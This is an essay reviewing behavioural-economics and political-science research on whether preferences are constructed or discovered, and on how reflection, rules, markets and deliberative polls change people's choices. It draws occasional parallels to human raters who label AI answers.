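Christopher Hsee asked people in the 1990s how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another one to compare it with.

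The same contrast exists in AI feedback, where a paid rater usually compares two answers and a user who presses thumbs-up usually sees one. Joint evaluation isn't always the better guide. Hsee later argued that it can make people pay for differences they would never notice afterwards. For example, someone comparing two speakers might pay more for slightly better sound, even though they will only hear one of them at home. The café rater might similarly reward small differences in tone that the person asking for advice would never notice, because that person reads only one answer.

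The price people say they would pay for an item can also depend on numbers that have nothing to do with it. In a 2003 study, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had 55 business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy various products at that price, and then named the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. But almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness, because people's prices made sense relative to each other even though the overall level was close to accidental.

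Later results have been much weaker. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found that random numbers had very little effect on prices. Two years later, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named a price for listening to unpleasant noises. The effect was about half the original size and wasn't statistically significant. Arbitrary numbers may move some prices a little, but we shouldn't expect a threefold difference.

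### Answers from people with no opinion

In all of these experiments, people respond to something in the question. Other people may answer without having an opinion on the issue. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

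Converse examined answers to a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The correlation between people's earlier and later answers was nearly the same over four years as over two. It would have been lower over four years if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that fewer than a fifth of the sample held a firm opinion and kept it, and that the others either said they had no opinion or answered as if at random. He called these seemingly random answers non-attitudes.

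Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the correlations would also stay flat if nearly everyone had a stable opinion and the questions were too vague to measure it well, because random measurement error doesn't build up over the years. After correcting for this error, he found that opinions were very stable. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder added in 2008 that averaging many questions on a topic makes people's positions look much more stable than any one question does.

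The arithmetic behind averaging is simple. If answers to one question correlate at 0.4 between two interviews, and k questions measure the same attitude with independent errors, the averages correlate at

0.4k/(1 + 0.4(k − 1))

With ten questions, this correlation is about 0.87. Converse's account can produce the same figure. Suppose 40% of people, split evenly between the two sides, take the same side on all ten questions every time, while the other 60% answer each question by flipping a coin. Averaging the ten answers cancels most of the randomness, and the correlation is again about 0.87. A high correlation for the whole group therefore doesn't prove that everyone in it has an opinion.

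Repeated answers from the same person are more informative. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiments, participants went against their own usual choice an average of 10–14% of the time on controversial pairs. Random choice would have produced a rate above 30%, which suggests that participants had leanings and made some errors. But they had volunteered to judge hundreds of cases, and few people have as clear a picture of housing policy or of how a chatbot should phrase a refusal.

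If a rater has no leaning, averaging their repeated answers can't reveal one, and five minutes of thought would produce their first opinion on the question.

### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

Paul Slovic concluded more broadly in 1995 that people often construct preferences while answering. In his view, they still have values. Everyone in these experiments would rather win $16 than $4 and would prefer a better chance of winning. But they have no ready-made figure for how much extra money makes up for a worse chance, so they work one out, and their method depends on the question.

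Charles Plott, an economist who had tried to discredit preference reversals, proposed a different interpretation in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people have underlying preferences, but in unfamiliar situations they answer impulsively and make systematic mistakes. With practice, feedback and something at stake, they discover what they want and their answers become stable. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied how incentives, repetition and markets affect reversals. Studies of this kind have had mixed results.

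The two views imply different effects of reflection. Suppose one group reads the disease problem in terms of lives saved and another in terms of deaths, and both then think for ten minutes. If Plott is right, and the ten minutes give people what they need to find their preference, the groups' answers should move closer together. They should also end up in roughly the same place whether people are told to list reasons, imagine the outcomes or explain the choice to a friend. If Slovic is right, the answers may stay apart, or they may come together at a point that depends on the instructions, because each instruction brings different considerations to mind.

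Plott's view is less encouraging for short reflection than it first seems, because the process he describes needs experience. People who price bets repeatedly and see what they earn can learn that they ask too much for the riskier ones, but five minutes of thought doesn't give them that feedback. So if reflection has no effect on answers to an unfamiliar question, that isn't strong evidence that people lack underlying preferences.

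Each view probably fits some preferences better than others. Shubatt and Yang use phone plans as an example. A plan at $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 plus $4.45, because five cents a month hardly matters. A plan at $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte is harder to compare with either, because the answer depends on how much data a person uses. In their experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to answer a repeated problem inconsistently when the trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest. When one option is plainly better, people have little need to construct a preference. Even Loomes and Pogrebna's participants, whose valuations differed so much from their choices, chose the safer bet 92% of the time when the alternative was £4 and only 14% of the time when it was £11.

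Preferences also seem to be more stable when people are familiar with the subject. In 2003 John List reported an experiment at a sports-card show, where he gave people one of two collectibles of similar value at random and offered to swap it for the other. If the item they received made no difference to their choice, about half should have swapped. About 45% of professional dealers did, compared with 23% of other visitors. Dealers may differ from other people in more than experience, but they at least knew what the items were worth to them. In Converse's interviews, too, people were far more consistent about which party they supported than about foreign aid or housing.

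For the café rater, an answer that adds up the rent correctly should beat an otherwise identical answer that gets the sum wrong, whether the rater chooses between them, scores them or puts a price on them. But few people have already decided how much warmth makes up for a missing warning about money, so when answers differ in those ways, the form of the question could decide the label.

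## Do people correct inconsistent choices when they are given a chance to reconsider?

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, an American statistician, to choose between imaginary bets. Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory of rational choice. After thinking it over, he changed an answer and later wrote that he had "corrected an error", though Allais didn't think the original answer was an error.

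Savage's account of the problem uses a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, because bet 1 makes them rich for certain. The same people often prefer bet 4 to bet 3, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize is five times larger. But the last column is the same for bets 1 and 2, and the same for bets 3 and 4. If you cover it, the two choices are identical. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, people should ignore outcomes that are the same either way, so anyone who picks bet 1 should also pick bet 3. Savage himself switched from bet 4 to bet 3. A defender of Allais would reply that the last column matters, because someone who chooses bet 2 and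 draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune, while someone who chooses bet 4 and draws it probably expected to win nothing anyway.

### Hearing the other side's argument

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people problems of this kind, showed them arguments about the principle and asked them to choose again. Few changed their answers, and the most common pattern was still to break the principle. But the money was imaginary and the group was small.

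Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 people and real payments, in online sessions of up to 45 minutes. After 30 choices, participants saw their answers to the two key problems again. Those who had broken the principle read Savage's argument for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument against it. The researchers told participants that they didn't have to agree with the argument, then asked both questions again.

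Before reading the arguments, 60 people broke the principle, and afterwards 61 did. In between, 32 people stopped breaking it and 33 started, so 65 people (44%) switched even though the total rose by only one.

The mix of violations also changed. At first, they were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern (the safer bet in the first problem and the riskier one in the second) and the reverse, which hardly anyone defends. After the arguments, 50 people gave Allais's pattern and only 11 gave the reverse. Reconsidering removed many violations that looked like slips, but it also persuaded some people to violate the principle for a reason.

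Of those who read Savage's case, 53% moved to his side, but only 36% of those who read Allais's case moved to his. If people were just obliging the experimenter, both arguments should have worked equally well. In another experiment, Kruse showed some people both arguments, and they were no more or less likely to switch than people who saw one. Some of the 65 would probably have changed their answers without any argument, and Humphrey and Kruse had no control group that simply answered twice. Random error alone is less likely to explain the move toward Allais's pattern.

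### Choosing a rule, then breaking it

An argument from an experimenter carries some authority. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid that influence by confronting people with rules they had chosen for themselves. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, in sessions of about an hour.

1. Participants read a series of rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unspecified bets. For each rule, they decided whether a computer should apply it to a later choice for them or whether they would rather make that choice themselves. They had to wait at least 30 seconds before deciding.
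2. They made 33 choices between bets, many of which the researchers had taken from earlier studies because people tended to break the rules on them.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the bets they had chosen. They could change the bets, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

One decision, drawn at random, determined each person's pay. It could come from any stage, so both original and revised answers could count.

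Between 82% and 90% of participants selected each of the six standard rules. To check that people weren't just accepting every rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each one, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". On average, only 11% selected these. But people who had selected a standard rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't selected it, a difference small enough to be chance.

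Nielsen and Rehbeck's sample screen shows how a revision works. The participant has selected a rule known as independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you would pick an option from a set of three, you should still pick it after one of the other two disappears. The bets are:

- Black: a 20% chance of $10
- Grey: a 40% chance of $6
- White: a 20% chance of $7

This participant chose black when black, grey and white were all available, but chose grey when only black and grey were. White is the same bet as black with a smaller prize, so there is no reason to take it, but it can make black look better by comparison. The revision screen showed the rule, both choices and an explanation of how following the rule would have led to a different choice. The participant could drop the rule, change nothing, or settle the conflict by choosing grey both times or black both times.

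Across all six rules, participants most often changed their bets:

| Rule | Changed bets to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way if the same question returns | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore the removal of an option you didn't pick | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a change in an outcome both bets share | 55% | 0% | 41% |
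| Keep your preference when both bets are mixed with the same third bet | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the bet with the better chances of larger prizes | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposite rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(The remaining cases involved both kinds of change, or new bets that still broke the rule.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often see their violations as mistakes. People who had selected opposite rules more often dropped the rule than changed their bets, which supports this conclusion.

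The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. People wanted to follow the last of the six rules more than any other, yet they left about half of their violations of it in place. They may have disagreed with the rule in that case, or failed to see how it applied to the bets on the screen. They may also have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise a violation of a given rule and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. But in another version of the experiment, which charged people $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, the share rose from 33% to 65%. Leaving a conflict alone is therefore weak evidence that someone has reflected and stands by an answer.

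### Would people follow any rule on the screen?

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, using only the rule about mixing bets and its opposite. When people had selected a rule and broken it, they changed their bets to fit it in 31% of cases, both for the standard rule and for its opposite.

This null result seriously weakens the case for treating revisions as improvements, at least for this rule. The two rules contradict each other, so revising choices to match both can't bring everyone closer to their idealized preferences. Some people may have been trying to look consistent, or may have trusted whichever rule they were shown. Poor understanding also contributed, because people who did worse on questions about the instructions were more likely to select the opposite rule.

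People also revised quickly. Those who changed their bets to fit the standard rule took 28 seconds on average before their first click, while those who dropped the rule took 41 seconds. Less reflective participants were more likely to change their bets to fit the rule. Among people who scored below average on a cognitive reflection test, made up of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, 36% changed their bets to fit the rule and 17% dropped it. Among people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. But one participant who switched said the bets that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and someone who finds a choice hard might reasonably let a rule decide it.

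*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original laboratory data. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated each violation as a separate observation, although some participants contributed many. The reanalysis corrected for this and examined each of the six rules separately. It found clear evidence that people corrected violations of the standard rule more often than violations of its opposite for only two rules, the one about removing an option and the one about preferring A to C. The test provides little evidence about the rule on repeated questions, because only 5% of participants had selected its opposite.

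They then ran a new online experiment on the removal rule in March 2025, with 451 Americans who took about 15 minutes. On average, people who had selected and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for people who had selected and broken its opposite. This tendency to return to the standard rule was much weaker than in the laboratory, where the figures were 71% and 17%. Many of the online participants can't have thought hard about the rules. Seventy-eight percent selected the standard rule and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% wanted a computer to follow both.

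Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but often fail to recognise violations of complicated ones. They also suggest that people who keep breaking the rule about mixing bets may really reject it. Both could be true. A clearer explanation could help people who haven't understood the conflict, but those who reject the rule have nothing to correct.

### Giving people a reason to disagree

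The way researchers present a rule can also make it look better than it is. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) write in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that putting sensible rules next to absurd ones may have made the sensible ones too attractive. They also cite a criticism by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design encouraged people to endorse the rules without showing them why they might not want to.

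Herweg and colleagues therefore offered 237 people in Bonn four standard rules and no opposites, calling them "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules". Sessions lasted about 90 minutes. On average, people selected a rule 61% of the time, with a range from 40% to 83%. The researchers also used bets where breaking a rule could protect people from regret. In this example, a random number from 1 to 100 determined what each bet paid:

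| Bet | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both bets give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the rule about better chances favours the first. Someone might still choose the second because they fear that if they took the first and the number was above 80, they would get nothing and know that the second would have paid €30.

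In the final stage, participants could revise all their choices related to a rule at once, whether or not they had broken it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person rejected the rule and went on breaking it. Of the violations that fitted either description, 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The exception was the rule about better chances, where the two were about equally common.

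The 70% figure leaves out many unclear cases. The study had 237 people and four rules, which makes 948 person-rule pairs, and the reported percentages imply that people initially broke the rule in about 380 of them. About 73 of these (19%) ended as mistakes, 167 (44%) as intentional violations and 140 (37%) as neither. The intentional group may also be too large, because it includes people who never selected the rule and left their answers unchanged, whether they had a considered objection or were just bored in the last half-hour.

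Reopening every choice does help show whether people were correcting mistakes or just answering differently the second time. Suppose someone picks black over grey 80% of the time, at random. Two answers will conflict 32% of the time. If this person answers both questions again from scratch, the new answers will agree 68% of the time, so most conflicts would seem to have been corrected, even without any reflection. Opposite rules can't rule this out, because someone who selected the opposite of the rule about repeated questions, but answered consistently, would satisfy that opposite rule only 32% of the time after answering again. Random answering would therefore also make people look more willing to follow the standard rule than its opposite.

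Herweg and colleagues' figures count against this explanation. By the same arithmetic, people initially followed the rule in about 568 cases and later broke it in only about seven, or 1%. When people revised their answers, they moved toward the rules far more often than away from them. Earlier answers stayed in place by default, which probably prevented most random switching. The default would also have hidden some real changes of mind, so 19% may understate how many people saw a mistake.

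### Reconsidering without a rule

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball tested reconsideration without mentioning a rule. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting the same decision in several forms. For example, a 25% chance of a gain can also be presented as a 50% chance of reaching a second stage, which offers a 50% chance of the gain. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed the answers together, explained the conflict and let the student choose again, over more than one round. On average, students moved toward consistency with nearly all the principles of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The exception involved regret, the same motive that Herweg and colleagues built into their bets.

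Breig and Feldman had participants divide money between risky prospects, then showed them their earlier decisions and let them revise, without describing a rule or pointing out any inconsistency. According to Herweg and colleagues' summary of the research, revised choices in this and similar studies tend to fit expected utility better. Since nobody tells participants what a consistent answer would look like, a wish to please the experimenter is a less plausible explanation here than in the studies with rules. But Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that if people don't know which principle is at stake, it is less clear that their second choice is better informed.

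Crosetto and Gaudeul used the same approach to study the effect of a useless third option like the white bet. They gave people time to change their minds and found that the extra option influenced quick choices more than later ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that short reflection helps, because adding a worse version of black shouldn't make black more attractive, whatever a person's tastes.

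But we can't tell from consistency alone which choice is right. The participant on Nielsen and Rehbeck's sample screen could choose grey both times, which pays $2.40 on average, or black both times, which pays $2.00 on average but offers a larger prize. Their table counts both as the same correction. If grey and black were chatbot answers, the reward model would get two labels for grey from one correction and two for black from the other. To find out whether reflection leads people toward a particular option, researchers would need to report which option people settle on and check whether they settle on the same one when the conflict appears in a different order.

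### Does thinking harder shrink framing effects?

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem provides a similar test. If reflection reduces the influence of wording, people's choices in the "saved" and "die" versions should differ less.

Sieck and Yates found in 1997 that wording affected people's choices less when they wrote down their reasons first. Miller and Fagley had reported a similar result in 1991, but in 2003 LeBoeuf and Shafir found no such benefit from asking people to justify their choices. In their study, people who said they enjoy thinking were as sensitive to the wording as others when they saw only one version of a question, but they answered more consistently than others when they saw both.

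That last finding does not show that people resist framing, because their answers can be consistent and still depend on which version they read first. Suppose someone reads the "saved" version first and picks the certain programme, then recognises the same problem in the "die" version and picks the certain programme again. Someone else reads the versions in the opposite order and picks the gamble twice. A feedback system that asks raters to resolve contradictions could produce the same kind of consistency.

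Experiments on time pressure have also had conflicting results. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich found in 2017 that framing effects grew when people had to choose very quickly between a sure amount and a gamble, but Svenson and Benson found smaller framing effects under time pressure in 1993. Igou and Bless argued in 2007 that thinking can strengthen a framing effect, because people who think more also read more into the details of the wording.

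The mixed results make sense if what people think about matters more than how long they think. A rater who spends five more minutes on the same screen may just find more reasons for the answer that already stood out. Seeing the question in another form at least gives the rater something new to consider, although the order of the two forms may still affect the choice.

### Can markets remove preference reversals?

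Economists have also tried to remove preference reversals, where people choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, through trading. In 1990 Chu and Chu bought and sold bets to profit from people's reversals, and most people stopped reversing after a few losses. Grether and Cox also found that the usual pattern of reversals disappeared in repeated markets with competition and feedback.

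This could mean that people were discovering what the bets were really worth to them, as Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis predicts. In 2003, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden proposed another explanation, which they called shaping, in which traders see the market price and move their own valuations toward it. They tested this with repeated auctions, focusing on a related inconsistency, the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up. Valuations tended to follow the previous round's price, as shaping predicts. Traders can become more consistent this way even if the price has little to do with what any of them originally wanted.

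Braga, Humphrey and Starmer showed in 2009 that the kind of market matters too. As people gained experience in some of the repeated auctions, the usual reversal faded but the opposite one became common, with people choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one.

Markets also give people information that a pause for thought does not, including other people's prices and the results of earlier bets. To separate the effect of seeing results from that of further thought, Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) gave people repeated choices of the kind Allais had put to Savage. Some participants could only think about the choices again, while others also saw each bet played out after they chose. Choices moved toward expected utility when people saw the outcomes, and moved less when they did not.

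## How far do opinions move in deliberative polls, and which part of the process moves them?

In deliberative polls, political scientists give people much more information and time to think than the experiments with repeated bets did. A random sample of the public spends about a weekend learning about an issue, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts, and answers the same survey before and after. James Fishkin, who proposed the method in 1988, wanted to know what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. His question is close to asking what the public's idealized preferences are, although the poll can only record reflective ones.

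Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. Experts and an advisory committee with opposing views check a briefing document that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal.
2. A polling organization surveys a random sample of people before they have seen any of this material.
3. The participants gather in one place and join randomly assigned small groups. A trained moderator makes sure that the group hears arguments from both sides, and gives no hint of their own view.
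4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in confidence. They never vote or try to reach a group decision, which should reduce the pressure to conform.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires but skips everything in between.

The control group supplies the retest baseline.

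### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed a deliberative poll in Dallas called America in One Room. From Thursday afternoon until Sunday lunch, they attended 90-minute sessions on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event. A control group of 844 people answered at about the same times.

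Fishkin and colleagues concentrate on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. Averaged over these proposals, the mean rating among Democrats moved by about 0.7 points and the mean among Republicans by about 1.1. The control group hardly moved. But the averages hide large differences between proposals:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
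| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.30, 2.44 | 7.90, 5.32 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87, 1.84 | 7.52, 5.72 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35, 6.49 | 4.61, 4.58 |

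The largest shift was on bonds for newborns, which 62% of Democrats supported before the weekend and 21% afterwards. Republicans moved most on sending undocumented immigrants home; their support fell from 79% to 40%. The smallest shifts, at 0.03 points, were among Democrats on repealing the Affordable Care Act and among Republicans on capital gains. These are all net changes, so even where the shift was small, many people may have changed their minds in opposite directions.

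The average gap between the parties also fell, from about 3.9 points to 3.0, and on 20 of the 26 proposals they converged significantly more than in the control group. People who began at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle on every proposal. Some of that would happen in any retest, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay or go down, but the movement was larger than in the control group on all 26.

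Convergence doesn't prove that anyone weighed the arguments. Suppose a discussion group has equal numbers of Democrats who rate a proposal 8 and Republicans who rate it 4. If everyone moves a quarter of the way toward the group's average of 6, the Democrats end at 7.5 and the Republicans at 4.5. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3, almost exactly as it did in Dallas, simply because everyone moved toward the average.

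Mixing of this kind would move the two parties in opposite directions without changing the overall average. But in Dallas, both parties' averages moved the same way on 19 of the 26 proposals. Some of those shifts were tiny, but both parties turned sharply against the bonds for newborns and toward the trade agreement. Something in the material or the discussion had pushed people in a particular direction. Democrats said they worried about the cost of some economic proposals and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different conditions.

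### What was left months later

Participants rated the proposals again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
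| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Less than a third of the shift on immigration remained, and about a sixth of the shift on foreign policy. The change on health care lasted, but it had been small. When Fishkin and colleagues compared these long-term changes with those in the control group, the effect of the weekend seemed to disappear.

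A year later, in October 2020, the researchers asked people how they planned to vote, but not what they thought of the proposals. Participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group, and more of them knew which party controlled each chamber of Congress.

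Part of the difference probably existed before anyone went to Dallas. Among those who answered in October, the share of Democrats was 3 points higher among participants than in the control group, and the share of Republicans was 5 points lower. That could account for about 8 of the 24 points. To adjust for such differences, the researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted people's votes from their characteristics and opinions in 2019, including their opinions of both candidates. The model still underestimated support for Biden among participants whose policy scores had been between 3 and 5. So the weekend may have affected some votes, but votes are a poor substitute for asking people whether they still held the opinions they had reported on the Sunday.

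Changes of opinion lasted somewhat better after a later poll on election rules, which more than 500 people attended online. *America in One Room: Democratic Reform*, a follow-up by Helena, one of the organizations behind both events, reports participants' views three months later. Republican support for letting citizens register to vote online rose from 30% to 48% over the weekend, then fell back to 38%. Republican support for restoring voting rights to people released from prison went from 35% to 57%, then to 48%. Support for random audits of ballots rose from 57% to 64% of the whole sample and stayed there. But Helena's summary may leave out changes that faded completely, because every change in policy opinion it includes was still statistically significant relative to the control group after three months.

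Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll isn't undermined when the opinion changes fade, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is a good defence if people drifted back because they forgot what they had learned, or because they went home to one-sided news and a bitter election campaign, since their Sunday answers were then better informed than their July ones.

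But people may have gone along with the strangers they had spent the weekend with, and returned to their own views at home. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' feelings toward Republicans warmed by 13 points and Republicans' feelings toward Democrats by 14, and this warmth had also faded considerably ten months later. If people were going along with the group, the July answers might be the better guide to what they value. We can't tell from the follow-up surveys which explanation is right, because we would expect the same pattern under both.

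### Reading at home and talking in the room

Several parts of a deliberative poll could change someone's mind: knowing in advance that they will have to discuss the issue, reading the briefing, attending the formal sessions and chatting over meals. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) separated the effect of the formal sessions from the rest by changing the order of the topics.

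In 2002, 133 people from in and around New Haven, Connecticut, met for a weekend to discuss whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax from new commercial developments. Half of the small groups started with the airport and half with the tax. Everyone answered the survey by telephone beforehand, again after the first session, and again at the end of the weekend.

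By the second survey, all the participants had received the same briefing and had the same reasons to prepare, but only half had formally discussed the tax. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by a research network that specializes in randomized trials, that half had shifted their opinions on the tax dramatically, while the other half hadn't changed theirs. Reading the briefing and expecting a discussion therefore seem to have done little by themselves. The experiment can't separate the effect of small-group talk from that of questions to experts, because each session included both.

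The two halves also reached the same result. At the start, tax sharing encouraged by the state would have beaten every other option in a majority vote, but by the end voluntary sharing would have. In each half, the change came while that half was discussing the tax. This is reassuring, because people who construct a preference during a discussion might have reached different results depending on what they discussed first.

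The airport sessions had only a slight effect. Over the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport and had mentioned tax sharing only seven times, so most people had probably already heard the arguments about the airport. Farrar and colleagues cite a similar pattern across seven deliberative polls, in which opinions moved less the more participants knew beforehand (a correlation of −0.61), though seven polls are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Across fifty measures of opinion in those polls, the average net shift was about 9% of the length of the scale, similar to the shifts of 7% and 11% among Democrats and Republicans in Dallas.

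An Australian study seems to point the other way. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer followed a citizens' jury, a small panel that hears evidence and then deliberates, considering a local environmental issue. Jurors' attitudes changed more while they received information than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer suggest that people do much of their deliberating in their own heads, as they take in the evidence and imagine how others would see it.

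The jury study had no control group, and the information phase always came first. Jurors who had already changed their minds during that phase had less reason to change them in the second, whatever its content. The two studies' findings may also be compatible. Jurors sat through the evidence together, whereas people in New Haven could skim the briefing at home or leave it unread. If opinions change when people pay close attention to new information, a day of evidence might change them much more than a briefing document would.

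### Guided thought compared with group discussion

To find out what discussion adds, researchers need a group that has to think about the same material alone. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, set this up with 402 constituents of two US senators. The topic was immigration reform, and the researchers told participants that the senators would receive a report on their responses. They randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

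- The control group had access to background reading and short videos about three approaches to reform, but could easily skip them.
- The individual group had to go through the same material and consider the same trade-offs. Screens stayed up for a minimum time so that people couldn't just click through.
- The public group considered the trade-offs in an online text discussion with a moderator and up to eight other people.

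People in the first two groups needed 10 to 20 minutes, while the discussions took 45 minutes to an hour. Afterwards, everyone answered 41 questions, and the researchers put the answers on a common scale from 0 to 100. Compared with the control group, individual thought raised the average by 3.3 points and group discussion by 5.8.

The 41 questions behind those figures covered satisfaction with the session, factual knowledge, emotions about immigration, trust in government, people's confidence that they could take part in politics and be heard, and whether they thought they had learned something or changed their minds. None covered people's positions on immigration policy, so the figures do not measure how far opinions on immigration moved.

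Discussion raised people's satisfaction with the session more than individual thought did (10 points compared with 4). It also did more for their enthusiasm (9 compared with 3) and their sense of having learned or changed their minds (9 compared with 5). People who thought alone gained more on the factual quiz (7 points, compared with 4 for people who talked), although that difference could easily be due to chance.

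The difference in time is a serious problem for the comparison, because the discussions lasted at least about three times as long as the solitary reflection. An hour of thinking alone might have done as well as an hour of talk. The discussion group also had to turn up at a fixed time, and 32 people who joined a discussion never completed the survey. Minozzi and colleagues reweighted the groups to balance their recorded characteristics, but this can't fully correct for differences in patience or interest. The experiment does show that, when software makes it hard to skip the material, 10 to 20 minutes alone can teach people something and leave them feeling that they have thought about the issue.

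### Writing down thoughts and answering arguments alone

An experiment in Singapore in 2016 came closer to testing private reflection on its own. Eighty-three university students gave their views on foreign workers. One group first read a four-section briefing on facts, competing viewpoints and policy issues. A second group answered open-ended questions, such as what they thought of relations between locals and foreigners, and wrote 163 words on average. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

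The researchers used one scale to measure how far students thought foreigners made important contributions, and another to measure antagonism, such as the feeling that there were too many foreigners in the country. The briefing lowered antagonism by 0.36 points on a five-point scale but had no clear effect on students' views of foreigners' contributions. Writing had no clear effect on either measure.

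Writing did make students more confident that their attitude was the right one to have. Those who had answered the questions rated its correctness 0.70 points higher on a nine-point scale, perhaps because they had been collecting reasons for it. They were no surer what their attitude was. Asking people who rate AI answers to justify their choices may carry a similar risk. If they record how much better one answer is, writing a justification might move them from "A slightly better" to "A much better" without making them reconsider whether A is better.

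But neither result is strong evidence. With about 41 students on each side of a comparison, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.6 standard deviations. On the antagonism scale, that is 0.46 points, or more than a tenth of the range. The experiment might well have missed a shift as large as the average one in a weekend deliberative poll. The confidence result is also uncertain because the writing had no significant effect when the researchers tested both of their confidence scales together.

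In a larger online experiment in Germany in the autumn of 2020, 286 citizens gave their views on whether foreigners who had lived in the country for at least five years should be able to vote. A control group read a neutral text about German elections. A second group read three arguments for the proposal and three against. A third group read the same arguments, then replied to one from each side in what looked like an online forum. The other people in the forum were invented, so participants were in effect deliberating alone.

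Average support started at 41 out of 100. A simple comparison showed no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and related opinions, people who had written replies were about 5 points less supportive than the control group. When asked for reasons on both sides, they also listed on average about half an argument more than the control group, and their reasoning was somewhat more complex.

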